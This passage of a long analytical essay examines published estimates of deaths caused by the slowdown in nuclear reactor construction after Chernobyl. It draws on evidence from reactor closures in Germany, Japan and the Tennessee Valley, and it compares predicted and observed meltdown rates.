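They then use the same rate for every fuel and every year. Coal emits 1.05 million tonnes per TWh in their figures, so it causes 42 deaths per TWh. Gas emits 0.44 million tonnes and causes about 18, more than six times the European rate. Using one rate for both fuels implies that each tonne of carbon dioxide from gas comes with as much harmful pollution as a tonne from coal, but it comes with much less.

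The method also doesn't account for improvements in American coal plants. In 2020 the United States used about 4,000 TWh of electricity, which emitted an average of 0.40 million tonnes per TWh. At 40 deaths per million tonnes, power plants would have killed 64,000 people that year. Henneman and colleagues attribute 1,600 deaths among older Americans to coal particles in 2020. Including younger people and gas plants would close only a small part of that gap.

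A more realistic death rate roughly halves the estimated toll. If the 31 Gt came from coal, the additional reactors would have replaced about 29,000 TWh of coal power. At the 22 deaths per TWh implied by Henneman and colleagues' figures for 1999 to 2007, that is about 640,000 deaths. The rate could be somewhat higher for the 1980s, if coal plants were dirtier then, and lower for the years after 2010. The estimate also assumes 200 additional reactors, most of which would have had to come from projects that nobody had started when the accident happened.

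### 318 million life-years

Makarin and colleagues, who studied fossil-fuel lobbying after Chernobyl, give by far the largest total. They calculate that the slowdown in reactor building after the accident led to the loss of 318 million life-years worldwide, including 141 million in the United States and 33 million in Britain.

Makarin and colleagues began with satellite measurements of haze from 2001 to 2020, which are a rough guide to the amount of fine particles in the air. They compared haze in the city nearest to each new nuclear plant before and after the plant opened. Outside China, haze fell by about a fifth, and the effect in China was larger. Haze had not been falling before the plants opened, which makes it less likely that builders chose places where the air was already improving.

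The next steps, which depend much more on assumptions, convert haze into fine particles and fine particles into life expectancy, using the University of Chicago's Air Quality Life Index. Multiplying the increase in life expectancy by the number of people affected gives 816,058 life-years gained for each nuclear plant.

To count the missing plants, they compared growth before and after Chernobyl. In the 34 countries that have ever had a reactor, the number of operating reactors grew more slowly after the accident, by an average of 0.301 a year in each country. Over 38 years, that makes:

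0.301 × 34 × 38 ≈ 389

Multiplying 389 by 816,058 gives roughly the published total.

People who die of air pollution lose about ten years of life on average, so 318 million life-years correspond to about 32 million deaths. Klement on Investing's *chernobyl killed 4 million people* divides by 80, the length of a whole life, and gets a much lower number. That would be right only if pollution killed people at birth, but it mostly kills the old and the sick.

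A toll of 32 million isn't plausible as the cost of the slowdown so far. If the 389 missing reactors had opened at a steady pace over 38 years, and each had generated 8 TWh a year, they would have produced:

389 × 8 × 38 ÷ 2 ≈ 59,000 TWh

That is less than in Lang's linear case. To prevent 32 million deaths, the reactors would have had to save about 540 lives per TWh, which is 19 times the European death rate for coal and more than twice the highest worldwide estimate.

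Two steps in the calculation explain most of the excess. One is counting each reactor as a plant. The 389 are reactors, but the 816,058 life-years are for a whole plant, and most plants have more than one reactor. In the United States, 54 plants have 93 reactors, about 1.7 each. The press has repeated the mistake. Reason's *Nuclear Energy Prevents Air Pollution and Saves Lives*, for instance, gives the total as 389 power plants.

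The other is the use of life expectancy. People gain the full increase only if they breathe the cleaner air for a lifetime, but the missing reactors would have run for just 19 years on average by now. Suppose that the 816,058 life-years, or about 82,000 deaths, are the benefit of a plant that runs for 60 years. With 1.7 reactors, it would generate about 820 TWh in that time:

82,000 ÷ 820 = 100 deaths per TWh

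This death rate is near the lower end of the newer worldwide estimates for coal, so the figure for a single plant may be reasonable. Applying that rate to 59,000 TWh gives about 6 million deaths instead of 32 million.

Even the figure of 6 million assumes that growth would have continued for another 38 years. Makarin and colleagues count 173 reactors in the United States as missing because of Chernobyl, although American utilities had placed their last order eight years before the accident. They offer their estimate as an illustration and warn that it "should not be interpreted literally". Alex Tabarrok of Marginal Revolution thinks the Chicago index is on the high side but that the main conclusion, that Chernobyl killed far more people by slowing nuclear construction than by releasing radiation, is almost certainly correct. That conclusion holds at any of the coal rates above, even if most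 of the 389 reactors would never have been built anyway.

### Assumptions the estimates share

All of these estimates extend an early trend for three or four decades, but new technologies often spread quickly and then slow down as they fill their market. Lang himself describes this pattern as an S-shaped curve that stays steep until a technology has captured about 80% of its market. Nuclear power supplied only a small share of the world's energy when it stalled, so it wasn't close to filling the world market. But several countries were closer to having all the reactors they could use. By the 1990s, France had so many that operators had to vary their output to follow demand, and a country in that position would not have kept building at its earlier pace.

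The estimates also hold electricity demand at its actual level. Lang calls this conservative, because cheap nuclear power would have led people to use more electricity. If they had used the extra to run more machines, the reactors would have replaced less coal. But some of it might have gone to the 1.2 billion people who had no electricity in 2015, or replaced wood, dung and coal in home stoves. Smoke from household fires kills about 4.3 million people a year, according to World Health Organization figures that Lang cites. Cheaper electricity could have saved some of them, but many are too poor or too far from a power line to benefit from a reactor, and nobody has included those deaths in a total.

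Missing reactors are less certain to have replaced coal than real ones. Kharecha and Hansen argue that real reactors replaced coal because efficient gas plants did not exist when utilities built most of them. But most of the missing electricity in Lang's projections falls after those gas plants became available. A utility without a reactor probably burned coal or oil in 1980 but may well have burned gas in 2005. The best evidence on which fuel missing reactors would have replaced comes from places where reactors closed.

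The estimates also depend on where the missing reactors would have been built. In 1985, democracies had 294 of the world's 363 reactors, according to Makarin and colleagues, and the slowdown was much larger there than elsewhere. If the missing reactors had been in the same countries, there might not have been enough coal power for them to replace. In the linear case, reactors generate about 4,550 TWh of additional electricity in 2015 alone. American coal plants generated only about 2,000 TWh a year in the early 2000s, and less later. Much of the rest would have had to replace coal in Asia, where many countries had few reactors to begin with and the slowdown was smaller.

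The estimates all treat the harm from coal as constant over time, but the American death rate from coal fell about tenfold in two decades. The Chinese and Indian rates are also about three times the European one. The same reactor could therefore have saved ten or more times as many lives in one country or decade as in another.

The emissions totals depend much less on which fuel the reactors would have replaced. If the reactors in Lang's linear case had replaced gas instead of coal, the number of deaths prevented would fall by about 95%, from 4.2 million to 0.2 million using the European rate for gas, while the emissions prevented would fall by about 40%, from 69 Gt to 42 Gt. The emissions totals still depend on how many more reactors one thinks would have been built. The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank founded by the former British prime minister, gives a much lower figure, 28.9 Gt since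 1991.

### The estimates side by side

The table applies Kharecha and Hansen's European death rates to all the estimates: 28.67 deaths per terawatt-hour for coal and 2.82 for gas. Where a source doesn't give the amount of electricity, the table uses a figure calculated from the number of reactors or from the emissions, assuming that the reactors replaced coal. The estimates can't be added together, because the American reactors that Poberejsky and Gex count as missing are also in the worldwide totals.

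At these rates, Lang's linear case gives 2.0 million deaths and Makarin and colleagues' estimate becomes 1.7 million, although the published totals differ by a factor of more than seven. The accelerating case is still far higher, but its author thinks it unlikely. One to two million deaths is therefore a reasonable central estimate for the whole stall if the missing reactors would have replaced coal. The toll could be several times higher if the newer worldwide death rates are right, and would be a few hundred thousand or less if the reactors would mostly have replaced gas.

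| Estimate | Period | Extra nuclear electricity | Deaths as published | Deaths at European rates | Emissions prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kharecha and Hansen, reactors that ran | 1971–2009 | 66,000 TWh | 1.84 million | 1.8 million | 64 Gt |
| Lang, linear | 1985–2015 | 69,000 TWh | 4.2 million | 2.0 million | 69 Gt |
| Lang, accelerating | 1976–2015 | 186,000 TWh | 9.5 million | 4.6 million | 174 Gt |
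| Poberejsky and Gex, more reactors (US only) | 1979–2020 | 29,000 TWh | 1.23 million | 0.8 million | 31 Gt |
| Poberejsky and Gex, more and larger reactors (US only) | 1979–2020 | at least 54,000 TWh | 2.26 million | at most 1.5 million | 57 Gt |
| Makarin and colleagues | 38 years after Chernobyl | 59,000 TWh | 318 million life-years (about 32 million deaths) | 1.7 million | no estimate |
| Tony Blair Institute | since 1991 | 29,000 TWh | no estimate | 0.8 million | 28.9 Gt |

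## What happened where reactors closed or stood idle

When a working reactor closes, other power plants have to replace its output immediately, and researchers can see which ones do. They still have to estimate what would have happened if the reactor had kept running, but only for a few years and for an existing grid.

### Germany's closures after Fukushima

Within days of the Fukushima accident in March 2011, the German government ordered eight reactors offline, and they never restarted. A ninth closed in 2015 and a tenth in 2017. The first eight closures make a good test because they came from a sudden political decision. If utilities had closed the reactors because demand was falling, the effects of the closures would be hard to separate from the effects of weaker demand.

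Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, estimated what other power plants would have generated if those ten reactors had stayed open:

1. They collected the hourly output of large German plants from 2015 to 2017, along with demand, weather, fuel costs and other conditions. They treated each border crossing as another power plant, so that imports could also rise or fall.
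2. They trained a machine-learning model on about 4.5 million of these observations to predict how hard each plant would run in given conditions.
3. They added the closed reactors back at 80% of their capacity and subtracted that output from the demand the other plants had to meet.
4. They used the model to predict every plant's output from 2010 to 2017, with and without the closures.
5. They converted the additional fuel use into pollution, and the pollution into deaths, using earlier estimates of the harm from some 400 large European coal plants.

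Winters, in *The Unintended Consequences*, lists yearly averages by fuel that match their results. The closures changed them as follows:

| Source | Output (TWh a year) | Deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | −53.2 | – |
| Hard coal | +28.5 | +905 |
| Lignite | +6.1 | +155 |
| Gas | +8.2 | +73 |
| Oil | +0.4 | +9 |
| Net imports | +10.2 | not counted |

Coal therefore replaced about 65% of the lost output, imports 19% and gas 15%. Coal's share was well below the 95% that Kharecha and Hansen assumed for the world, even though the country burned a lot of coal. The total is about 1,140 deaths a year, or 21 per TWh of nuclear electricity lost. Kharecha and Hansen's European death rates would give 19 per TWh for the same mix of fuels.

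Jarvis and colleagues put the cost of the closures at $12.2 billion a year, including $8.7 billion for deaths from air pollution. Against this, Germany had less risk of an accident and less waste to store. They value both together at $3 per megawatt-hour (MWh), so the saving is:

53.2 million MWh × $3 ≈ $160 million a year

They round this to $0.2 billion. The journal version (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022), which has the same title and uses data up to 2019, gives a lower cost of €3 billion to €8 billion a year, still mostly from deaths. The often-quoted figure of 1,100 deaths a year comes from the 2020 working paper. A lower cost doesn't necessarily mean fewer deaths, because the cost also depends on the value placed on a life. In the working paper, valuing a life at $3 million instead of $7.9 million cut the cost to $6.4 billion.

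The closures look bad even on much more pessimistic assumptions about reactors. If accidents and waste cost ten times as much, the saving would be about $1.6 billion a year, still well below €3 billion. Jarvis and colleagues calculated how likely an accident would have to be to justify the closures. At $12 billion a year, 21 years of lost output would cost about $250 billion. The highest estimate of the cost of Fukushima is about $750 billion, so the closures would be justified only if Germany had at least a one-in-three chance of an accident that bad in those 21 years. Using the published costs, the chance would have to be roughly 10% to 25%. By an estimate they cite, the whole world has an even chance of an accident on that scale every 60 to 150 years. Germany had less than 4% of the world's reactors, so its own chance over the 21 years was about 1% at most.

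The number of deaths is less certain than the change in output. On data held back from training, the model explained 93% of the variation in plants' annual output, although nobody could test it this way on the years before 2015. Jarvis and colleagues checked the deaths using readings from air pollution monitors near the plants and got about 540 a year, valued at $4.3 billion, which is about half the main estimate of 1,100. But this check counted only people living within 20 km of a plant, about 7.5% of Germans, and particles travel much further. Toulouse School of Economics' *The costs of nuclear phase-out in Germany* (2020) adds that the main estimate leaves out people in neighbouring countries.

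Another difficulty is that Germany had already decided in 2000 to close all its reactors by 2022, and Angela Merkel's government had extended their lives only months before Fukushima. The 2011 decision gave up many years of nuclear output that the extension would have allowed, but it mainly brought forward closures already planned in 2000. Under that earlier plan, some of the oldest reactors would probably have shut before 2017 anyway.

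### Whether renewables filled the gap

Environmental organisations argue that wind and solar power replaced the German reactors, and simple totals support this. Germany's renewable capacity more than doubled between 2010 and 2017, from 52 GW to 113 GW. Coal output stayed roughly constant, and net electricity exports rose from 3.5 TWh to 33.5 TWh a year.

But the closures could have caused more coal burning even though coal output did not rise. Suppose a country gets 75 TWh from coal and 25 TWh from reactors, and then builds wind farms that generate 25 TWh. If it closes the reactors, it still needs 75 TWh from coal, whereas keeping them would reduce that to 50 TWh. The closures are therefore responsible for 25 TWh of coal power, although a chart of the country's electricity would show wind replacing nuclear power.

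The argument about renewables therefore holds only if the closures led Germany to build more of them. Jarvis and colleagues doubt that it built many more, because the government guaranteed renewable producers an above-market price with or without the closures. They also compared the year before March 2011 with the year after, which was too short a time to build much in response. Between those two years, average nuclear output fell by about 5 GW. Output from hard coal rose by 2 to 3 GW and from gas by about 2 GW, and lignite added about 1 GW when demand was low.

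The argument has some force over a longer period. After deciding on the closures, Germany raised its 2020 target for renewables from 30% to 35% of electricity, a difference of roughly 30 TWh a year. When Jarvis and colleagues attributed all of this increase to the closures, their estimate of the yearly cost fell from $12.2 billion to $10.4 billion, and the part due to air pollution fell by about an eighth. These are averages over a period when the additional renewables were still growing. By the end, the additional renewables would have equalled more than half of the lost nuclear output, so the harm in later years was probably below the average. Deschenes (2022) says in *Out of phase* that coal and imports were still the main replacements in 2019, even allowing for faster investment in renewables.

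Two estimates that use data from after Germany's last reactors closed in April 2023 differ by a factor of about four. Núñez-Mujica, Pineda and colleagues (2026), in *The German Nuclear Phase-Out*, a report for the campaign group WePlanet, calculate that Germany had lost 1,086 TWh of nuclear electricity by March 2026, and that this loss caused 24,500 deaths and 950 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions. *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg*, a preprint that uses hourly data, estimates that 5,800 deaths and 230 million tonnes of emissions were avoidable.

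Both estimates imply about 25 deaths per million tonnes, so they differ almost entirely because of how much coal power each includes. Núñez-Mujica and colleagues assume that, without the phase-out, German reactors would have matched their 2010 output every year until 2026, although the plan of 2000 would have closed the last of them by 2022. They also assume that coal replaced 98% of the lost output until 2023, though they agree that renewables replaced most of it by volume. Their total is best read as the most lives Germany could have saved by closing coal plants instead of reactors. They wrongly say that this total is six times the most pessimistic estimate for Chernobyl, since some researchers have projected 60,000 deaths or more from that accident.

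### Higher prices and cold weather in Japan

All of Japan's reactors stopped running after Fukushima, and fossil fuels replaced them at a higher cost. In *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2021) studied how the higher electricity prices affected health. They found that households used less energy, including for heating, and more people died in very cold weather as a result. These deaths are separate from those caused by air pollution, and the worldwide estimates of the stall's death toll don't include them.

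An earlier version, *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019), concluded that higher prices had killed more people than the accident itself. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2020) explain the comparison in a brief for the Cato Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets. They count 1,232 deaths from the evacuation and project 130 from radiation, 1,362 in all. If the effect they measured applied to the whole country, higher prices would probably have killed more people than that within four years.

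That means at least 340 deaths a year. But the official count of evacuation deaths had reached 2,313 by September 2020. At that rate, deaths from higher prices would take nearly seven years to match the evacuation deaths, so the comparison depends on how long prices stayed high. The comparison no longer appears in the abstract of the final version. The result also depends on price being the reason people used less energy, and appeals to save electricity after the disaster could have had the same effect.

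In Germany, this effect was probably much smaller. Jarvis and colleagues found that the closures raised wholesale prices by 3.9%, and the wholesale price was only about a quarter of what households paid. If suppliers passed on the whole increase, bills would have risen by about 1%.

Pushker Kharecha, who co-wrote the estimate that nuclear power prevented 1.84 million deaths, and Makiko Sato studied Japan and Germany in *Implications of energy and CO2 emission changes in Japan and Germany* (2019). They found that emissions rose only a little after Fukushima, because renewable output reached record levels and total energy use held steady or fell. They also found that both countries could have avoided many deaths and large emissions by cutting coal and gas instead of nuclear power.

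These findings are compatible because the first compares emissions with their earlier level and the second with what they could have been. But the second comparison assumes the best available policy, which neither country would necessarily have chosen. It is also less realistic for Japan, where the earthquake and tsunami had wrecked some reactors and the government had good reason to inspect the rest before restarting them.

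### Idle reactors in the Tennessee Valley

In 1985 the Tennessee Valley Authority, a utility owned by the US government, shut down its Browns Ferry and Sequoyah nuclear plants, and both stayed closed for several years. Many of the missing reactors would have been starting up that decade. The economist Edson Severnini studied the effects of the shutdown in *Nuclear Shutdown, Coal Power Generation, and Infant Health*, a paper first circulated in 2014 and published in *Nature Energy* in 2017. Severnini attributes the shutdown to regulators' closer scrutiny of reactors after Three Mile Island.

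Coal plants in the region replaced almost all of the lost output, according to climatechange.ie's report on the study. Some increased their output much more than others, so Severnini could compare places where pollution rose a lot with places where it rose less. Nearly a quarter of the additional coal power came from one plant, Paradise in Kentucky. In the 18 months after the shutdown, the particle concentration around Paradise rose by 27%.

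Average birth weight fell by about 134 grams after the shutdown, and by 5.4% in the counties with the most coal pollution, according to Eagle News' *Surge in coal pollution led to smaller newborns*. Severnini adjusted for characteristics of the child, the mother and the county. Still, this is a very large effect for an increase in particles of about a quarter, and something else may have changed in the same places. The study measured birth weight and gives no death toll. Its evidence on fuel is stronger, and supports the assumption that a reactor missing from a coal-burning region in the 1980s meant more coal was burned.

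### What closures would do in the United States now

In *Nuclear Power Generation Phase-Outs Redistribute US Air Quality and Climate-Related Mortality Risk*, Freese, Chossiere and colleagues (2023) modelled the closure of every American reactor. They first simulated which power plants would run instead, then how their pollution would spread and react in the air. In an earlier version of the paper, *Nuclear and Coal Power Generation Phaseouts Redistribute U.S. Air Quality*, coal, gas and oil replaced the nuclear output.

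The closures would cause about 5,200 more deaths from air pollution a year, according to S&P Global's *Total US nuclear shutdown would increase air pollution mortality* (2023). American reactors generate about 780 TWh a year, so that is:

5,200 ÷ 780 ≈ 6.7 deaths per TWh

This is about a third of the German figure, as expected for a country with more gas and cleaner coal plants. S&P Global also reports 80,000 to 100,000 deaths from the effects on the climate. That would be at least fifteen times the number of deaths from air pollution, but the estimate is far less certain because it depends on how people cope with a hotter world.

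The model's main weakness is its unrealistic assumption that all the reactors would close at once with nothing built to replace them. With years of warning, utilities could add gas plants, wind farms or solar panels, and the toll would be lower.

The harm from closing a single plant can also be far below the national average. Indian Point, north of New York City, shut its last reactor in April 2021, the year after the state's last coal plant closed. Its two reactors could generate about 16 TWh a year. At European death rates, replacing that output with gas would kill about 45 people a year, while replacing it with coal would kill about 460. Gas would still do considerable harm to the climate, since it emits more than half as much carbon dioxide as coal.

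### Comparing whole countries

Not everyone agrees that nuclear power reduces emissions. Sovacool, Schmid and colleagues (2020) compared 123 countries in *Differences in carbon emissions reduction between countries pursuing renewable electricity versus nuclear power*. Countries with more renewable electricity tended to have lower carbon emissions, but those with more nuclear power did not. The researchers also suggested that a country that commits to either nuclear power or renewables builds less of the other.

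Fell, Gilbert and colleagues reanalysed the same data for the same periods in *Nuclear power and renewable energy are both associated with national decarbonization* (2022). They found that more nuclear power does go with lower emissions, as more renewable electricity does.

Much of the disagreement is about what to compare. Sovacool and colleagues compared countries with one another (a cross-section). Fell and colleagues revised that comparison and added a panel analysis, which follows the same countries over time. Suppose a cold, industrial country emits 8 tonnes of carbon dioxide per person with reactors and would emit 10 without them, while a warm, poorer country with no reactors emits 3. Comparing the two countries would associate nuclear power with 5 tonnes more per person, but comparing the first country before and after it built its reactors would associate nuclear power with 2 tonnes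 less.

A cross-section can adjust for income, but it is hard to adjust for every other difference between countries, such as climate, industry and coal reserves. A panel removes any difference that stays constant over time. It can still mislead if something else changed in the same years, and it is of little use for countries whose nuclear output hardly varied.

The cross-country comparison could also have missed a real effect. In ANS's *NIA says we need both nuclear and renewables to protect the climate*, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a group that promotes new reactors, objects that the study counted emissions from several sectors of the economy, so differences in other sectors could hide the effect of cleaner electricity. Only 31 of the countries had reactors, which makes a moderate effect harder to detect. When a critic raised the difference in sample sizes, Sovacool replied that the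 study had tested nuclear and renewable countries separately, in two periods each, and that regression was a sensible way to look for an association. Regression was sensible, but failing to find an association is weak evidence that reactors don't reduce emissions, especially when fossil-fuel plants visibly generate more after reactors close.

The argument that nuclear power crowds out renewables is more serious. Germany raised its renewables target after 2011, which is roughly what we would expect if the argument were right. But even when Jarvis and colleagues credited the closures with the full increase in the target, most of the harm remained.

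### Closing a reactor and not building one

The evidence of harm is much stronger for closing a working reactor early than for not building one. By the time a reactor is working, its owner has already paid most of its lifetime cost. Jarvis and colleagues assume that German reactors cost about $10 per MWh to run, when electricity sold for about $45. They cite an estimate that keeping the reactors open longer would have required investing about €500 million in each. A new reactor costs billions, and a country that doesn't build one can spend the money on wind farms, insulation or scrubbers for its coal plants.

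Closing a reactor also leaves less time to find a replacement than deciding not to build one. When Germany shut eight reactors in March 2011, it had to replace their output with power from plants it already had, which burned mostly coal and gas. A utility that decides against a new reactor has about a decade before it would have needed the electricity. It may still build a coal plant, as many did in the 1970s, but it can choose something else, and demand may turn out lower than expected.

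The closure studies therefore can't confirm the estimate of one to two million deaths from the whole stall, which assumes that every missing reactor would have replaced coal. The Tennessee Valley case makes that assumption more believable for coal-burning regions in the 1980s. The estimate looks too high for later decades, because coal replaced only about two thirds of the lost nuclear output even in Germany, and American coal plants have become much cleaner.

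## What the caution prevented, and whether it was excessive

Most reactors ran under strict safety rules, so nuclear power's low death rate does not prove that the rules were too strict. The rate may be low because reactors are so safe that much of the caution was wasted, or because they are dangerous and the caution worked. Similarly, if a town hasn't flooded since it built a high wall, we can't tell from that alone whether a lower wall would have been enough.

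Chernobyl is the closest thing to a test of laxer rules. Its reactor was unstable at low power and had no containment building. The accident shows that basic rules matter, but it doesn't show whether the many requirements that American regulators added in the 1970s were worth having. Judging those requires estimating how likely a serious accident was and how much the rules reduced the risk.

### Predicting meltdowns

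In 1966 General Electric calculated that its reactors had a one-in-a-million chance of a catastrophic failure each year. It assumed that each of three major subsystems would fail once in a hundred years, and that the failures were independent, as Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, explains:

1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, known as WASH-1400, was far more thorough. Norman Rasmussen, a professor at MIT, led the three-year government project. His team used fault trees, which trace an accident back through the combinations of broken parts and human mistakes that could cause it. They estimated a probability for each failure, multiplied the probabilities along each path, and added up the paths. They concluded that a reactor had a 1 in 20,000 chance of melting down each year, which for 100 reactors means one meltdown every 200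 years on average.

Critics attacked the study from the start, and in 1977 the NRC appointed a committee under the physicist Harold Lewis to review it. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, approved of the method but could not tell whether the calculated risk was too high or too low. They were sure only that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty. It had not dealt properly with single events that disable several systems at once, which lowered the risk estimate, but it had also not accounted for operators improvising, as the staff at Browns Ferry had done during a fire in 1975, which raised it.

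Others took firmer positions but disagreed with each other. According to the anti-nuclear group WISE International, Henry Kendall of the Union of Concerned Scientists argued in 1977 that the study probably underestimated both the likelihood and the consequences of accidents. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety* study concluded that the risk was most likely 12 times lower than Rasmussen's figure and at most four times higher.

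The NRC accepted the Lewis report and disowned WASH-1400's executive summary. The Three Mile Island accident happened two months later. It involved a small loss of cooling water and operator mistakes, both of which WASH-1400 had identified as major contributors to the risk, according to *The Reactor Safety Study*, a short history by the NRC's historian. WASH-1400 was evidently better at showing how a meltdown could happen than at estimating how often one would.

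### How often reactors have melted down

Researchers can also divide the number of past accidents by reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects* (Rose and Sweeting, 2018) counts four meltdowns at power reactors by the end of 2011: one in Scotland in 1967, then Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. Raju's list includes two partial meltdowns at Saint-Laurent in France and one at Greifswald in East Germany, and counts the three Fukushima reactors separately. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016), a report for the NRC, also gives figures for American reactors alone. The World Nuclear Association, an industry group, counts only Chernobyl and Fukushima as major accidents in *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors*.

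| Count | Accidents | Reactor-years | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raju | 8 | 15,247 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Raju, with Fukushima as one accident | 6 | 15,247 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Rose and Sweeting | 4 | 14,766 | 1 in 3,700 |
| Siu and colleagues, United States only | 1 | 3,840 | 1 in 3,800 |
| World Nuclear Association, major accidents | 2 | 18,500 | 1 in 9,250 |

The rates are very uncertain because there have been so few accidents. Rose and Sweeting's 95% confidence interval runs from 1 in 1,442 reactor-years to 1 in 13,548. At their central rate, the world's 443 reactors would have about three meltdowns in 25 years.

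All of these rates are higher than 1 in 20,000. At 1 in 20,000, the expected number of meltdowns in 14,766 reactor-years is 0.74, and the chance of four or more is under 1%. But WASH-1400 covered American reactors, not Soviet ones. In 3,840 American reactor-years, the expected number is 0.19 and the chance of at least one is about one in six, so Three Mile Island alone doesn't refute Rasmussen's estimate.

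Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2016), in *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power*, collected 216 accidents and incidents at all kinds of nuclear facilities to avoid relying on a handful of meltdowns. They measured each by its cost in dollars, including an allowance for deaths. Events costing at least $20 million have become substantially rarer per reactor since the 1960s, with a clear drop after Chernobyl, and there is now about one a year worldwide. But Chernobyl and Fukushima account for 84% of the total cost.

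In an earlier version, *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015), they fitted a curve to the costs of accidents since 1980. If an accident costs at least $20 million, the probability that it costs at least x million is about (20/x)^0.55. Fukushima cost $166 billion, so the chance that such an accident turns out at least as expensive is:

(20/166,000)^0.55 ≈ 0.7%

With one accident a year, the world would have an even chance of another Fukushima within about 100 years. This is in the middle of the published range of 60 to 150 years, which Jarvis and colleagues used to assess Germany's closures. The estimate depends heavily on the shape of the curve for the most severe accidents, and there are hardly any of those to check it against.

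### Why predicted and observed rates differ

Predictions of risk are too low when they treat failures as independent but one cause produces many of them. Fukushima had 13 backup diesel generators. Raju calculates that if each had a 10% chance of failing in a given year, independently of the rest, the chance of exactly 12 failing would be about 1 in 85 billion. The tsunami disabled 12 of them at once.

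Many risk studies have also left out whole classes of accident, such as those that begin with an earthquake or while a reactor is shut down. Wheatley and colleagues quote specialists who say that critics often compare these partial estimates with the total number of accidents. The Union of Concerned Scientists also objects that risk studies assumed plants always complied with safety requirements, when plants reported more than a thousand violations a year.

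The observed rate can also mislead, because it averages over very different reactors and decades. Siu and colleagues point out that it treats today's plants the same as those from before Three Mile Island. Risk estimates, most made since 2008, for 61 American reactors range from about 1 in 250,000 to 1 in 10,000 a year, with a median of 1 in 20,000. The median matches the WASH-1400 estimate, but largely by coincidence, since the older study did not quantify the risk from fires, floods and earthquakes.

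Manufacturers claim much lower accident rates for new designs. Westinghouse calculated that an AP1000 would suffer core damage once in about 2 million years. Raju argues that the accident record rules out rates this low, even if safety has improved exponentially. The record is a good reason to distrust Westinghouse's method, but Raju's data end in 2012, before any AP1000 had started up, so they can't show how safe that reactor is.

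### How many Chernobyls would cancel the benefit

Kharecha and Hansen estimate that nuclear power prevented an average of 76,000 deaths a year from 2000 to 2009, mostly by replacing coal. Dividing that figure by Chernobyl's death toll gives the number of such accidents each year that would have cancelled the benefit. If the reactors had replaced only gas, the benefit would have been about a tenth as large.

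| Deaths per accident | Break-even if reactors replaced coal | Break-even if reactors replaced gas |
|---|---|---|
| 433 | 176 a year | 18 a year |
| 4,000 | 19 a year | 2 a year |
| 60,000 | 1.3 a year | 1 every 8 years |

The low end of Kharecha and Hansen's range is 19,000 deaths prevented a year. Even at that figure, and with the highest estimate of Chernobyl's death toll, it would have taken a Chernobyl every three years to cancel the benefit. The actual rate was far lower. There has been one Chernobyl in more than 15,000 reactor-years, which is about one every 34 years for a fleet of 440 reactors.

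This shows that having reactors was better than burning coal, but not that the rules were too strict. Looser rules would have meant more reactors and also more accidents per reactor. Suppose that they had enlarged the fleet by a fraction g and made each reactor m times as dangerous. The change breaks even when the additional lives saved equal the additional deaths from accidents:

g × B = A × ((1 + g) × m − 1)

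B is the yearly benefit of the existing fleet, 76,000 lives against coal or 7,600 against gas. A is the yearly toll of accidents. One Chernobyl every 34 years, at 60,000 deaths each, makes A about 1,800. Solving for m shows how much more dangerous reactors could have become before looser rules cost more lives than they saved:

| Fuel replaced | Fleet 20% larger | Fleet twice as large |
|---|---|---|
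| Coal | 8 times | 22 times |
| Gas | 1.6 times | 2.7 times |

If each accident caused 4,000 deaths instead, every figure in the table would be above ten. Regulators could therefore have relaxed the rules a lot where coal was the alternative, but possibly very little where gas was.

Nobody knows how much the rules reduced the risk. Rose and Sweeting found that recorded accidents and incidents fell from 0.01 per reactor-year in 1963 to 0.004 in 2010, a factor of 2.5, but the decline was not apparent in a smaller list compiled by *The Guardian*. According to Siu and colleagues, the estimated chance of a meltdown somewhere in the United States fell from about 1% a year in the mid-1990s to 0.5%, partly because plants improved and partly because analysts changed their models. These figures suggest that decades of rules and experience made reactors two or three times safer, which would not justify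 rules that kept many reactors from replacing coal. But both comparisons start too late to include some of the most important improvements, such as containment.

### Land, money and waste

Deaths are only part of the harm from an accident. Large areas around Chernobyl remain uninhabitable, and governments have spent nearly a trillion dollars on cleanup and compensation, according to Hinderstein. At the $6 million per life that Wheatley and colleagues use, a trillion dollars is equivalent to about 167,000 deaths, nearly three times the highest estimate of how many people Chernobyl killed.

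Converting the financial cost into deaths and adding it to the highest death toll makes each such accident equivalent to 227,000 deaths. Nuclear power would then break even with coal at one accident every three years, and with gas at one every 30 years. The real rate of one every 34 years is close to the break-even rate for gas, so if reactors had replaced only gas, an accident like Chernobyl could have cancelled nearly the whole health benefit.

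But a fair comparison must include the other costs of gas. Gas plants would have emitted roughly 1.5 billion tonnes more carbon dioxide a year than the reactors. If each tonne does only $20 of harm, the harm comes to $30 billion a year, about the same as a trillion-dollar accident every 34 years.

Some of the money spent after accidents is itself a result of caution. A smaller evacuation at Fukushima, for instance, would have cost less.

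Waste is harder to include in a death count. Kharecha and Hansen's death rate for nuclear power covers waste disposal, but used fuel stays dangerous for many thousands of years, and no present-day count can include deaths from future leaks. In *Non-Economic Matters Involved in Future Nuclear Deployment*, Deutch (2026) lists waste, accidents, fuel technology and weapons as issues that could decide the future of nuclear power regardless of its economics.

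War adds a risk that the accident record hardly covers. Russian troops have occupied Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, the largest in Europe, since 2022. In February 2025, a Russian drone damaged the $2.6 billion shelter over Chernobyl's destroyed reactor.

### Nuclear weapons

A nuclear power programme can help a country build nuclear weapons. It trains engineers, and its reactors produce plutonium, which a reprocessing plant can separate for use in a bomb. The plants that enrich uranium for fuel can also enrich it further for weapons.

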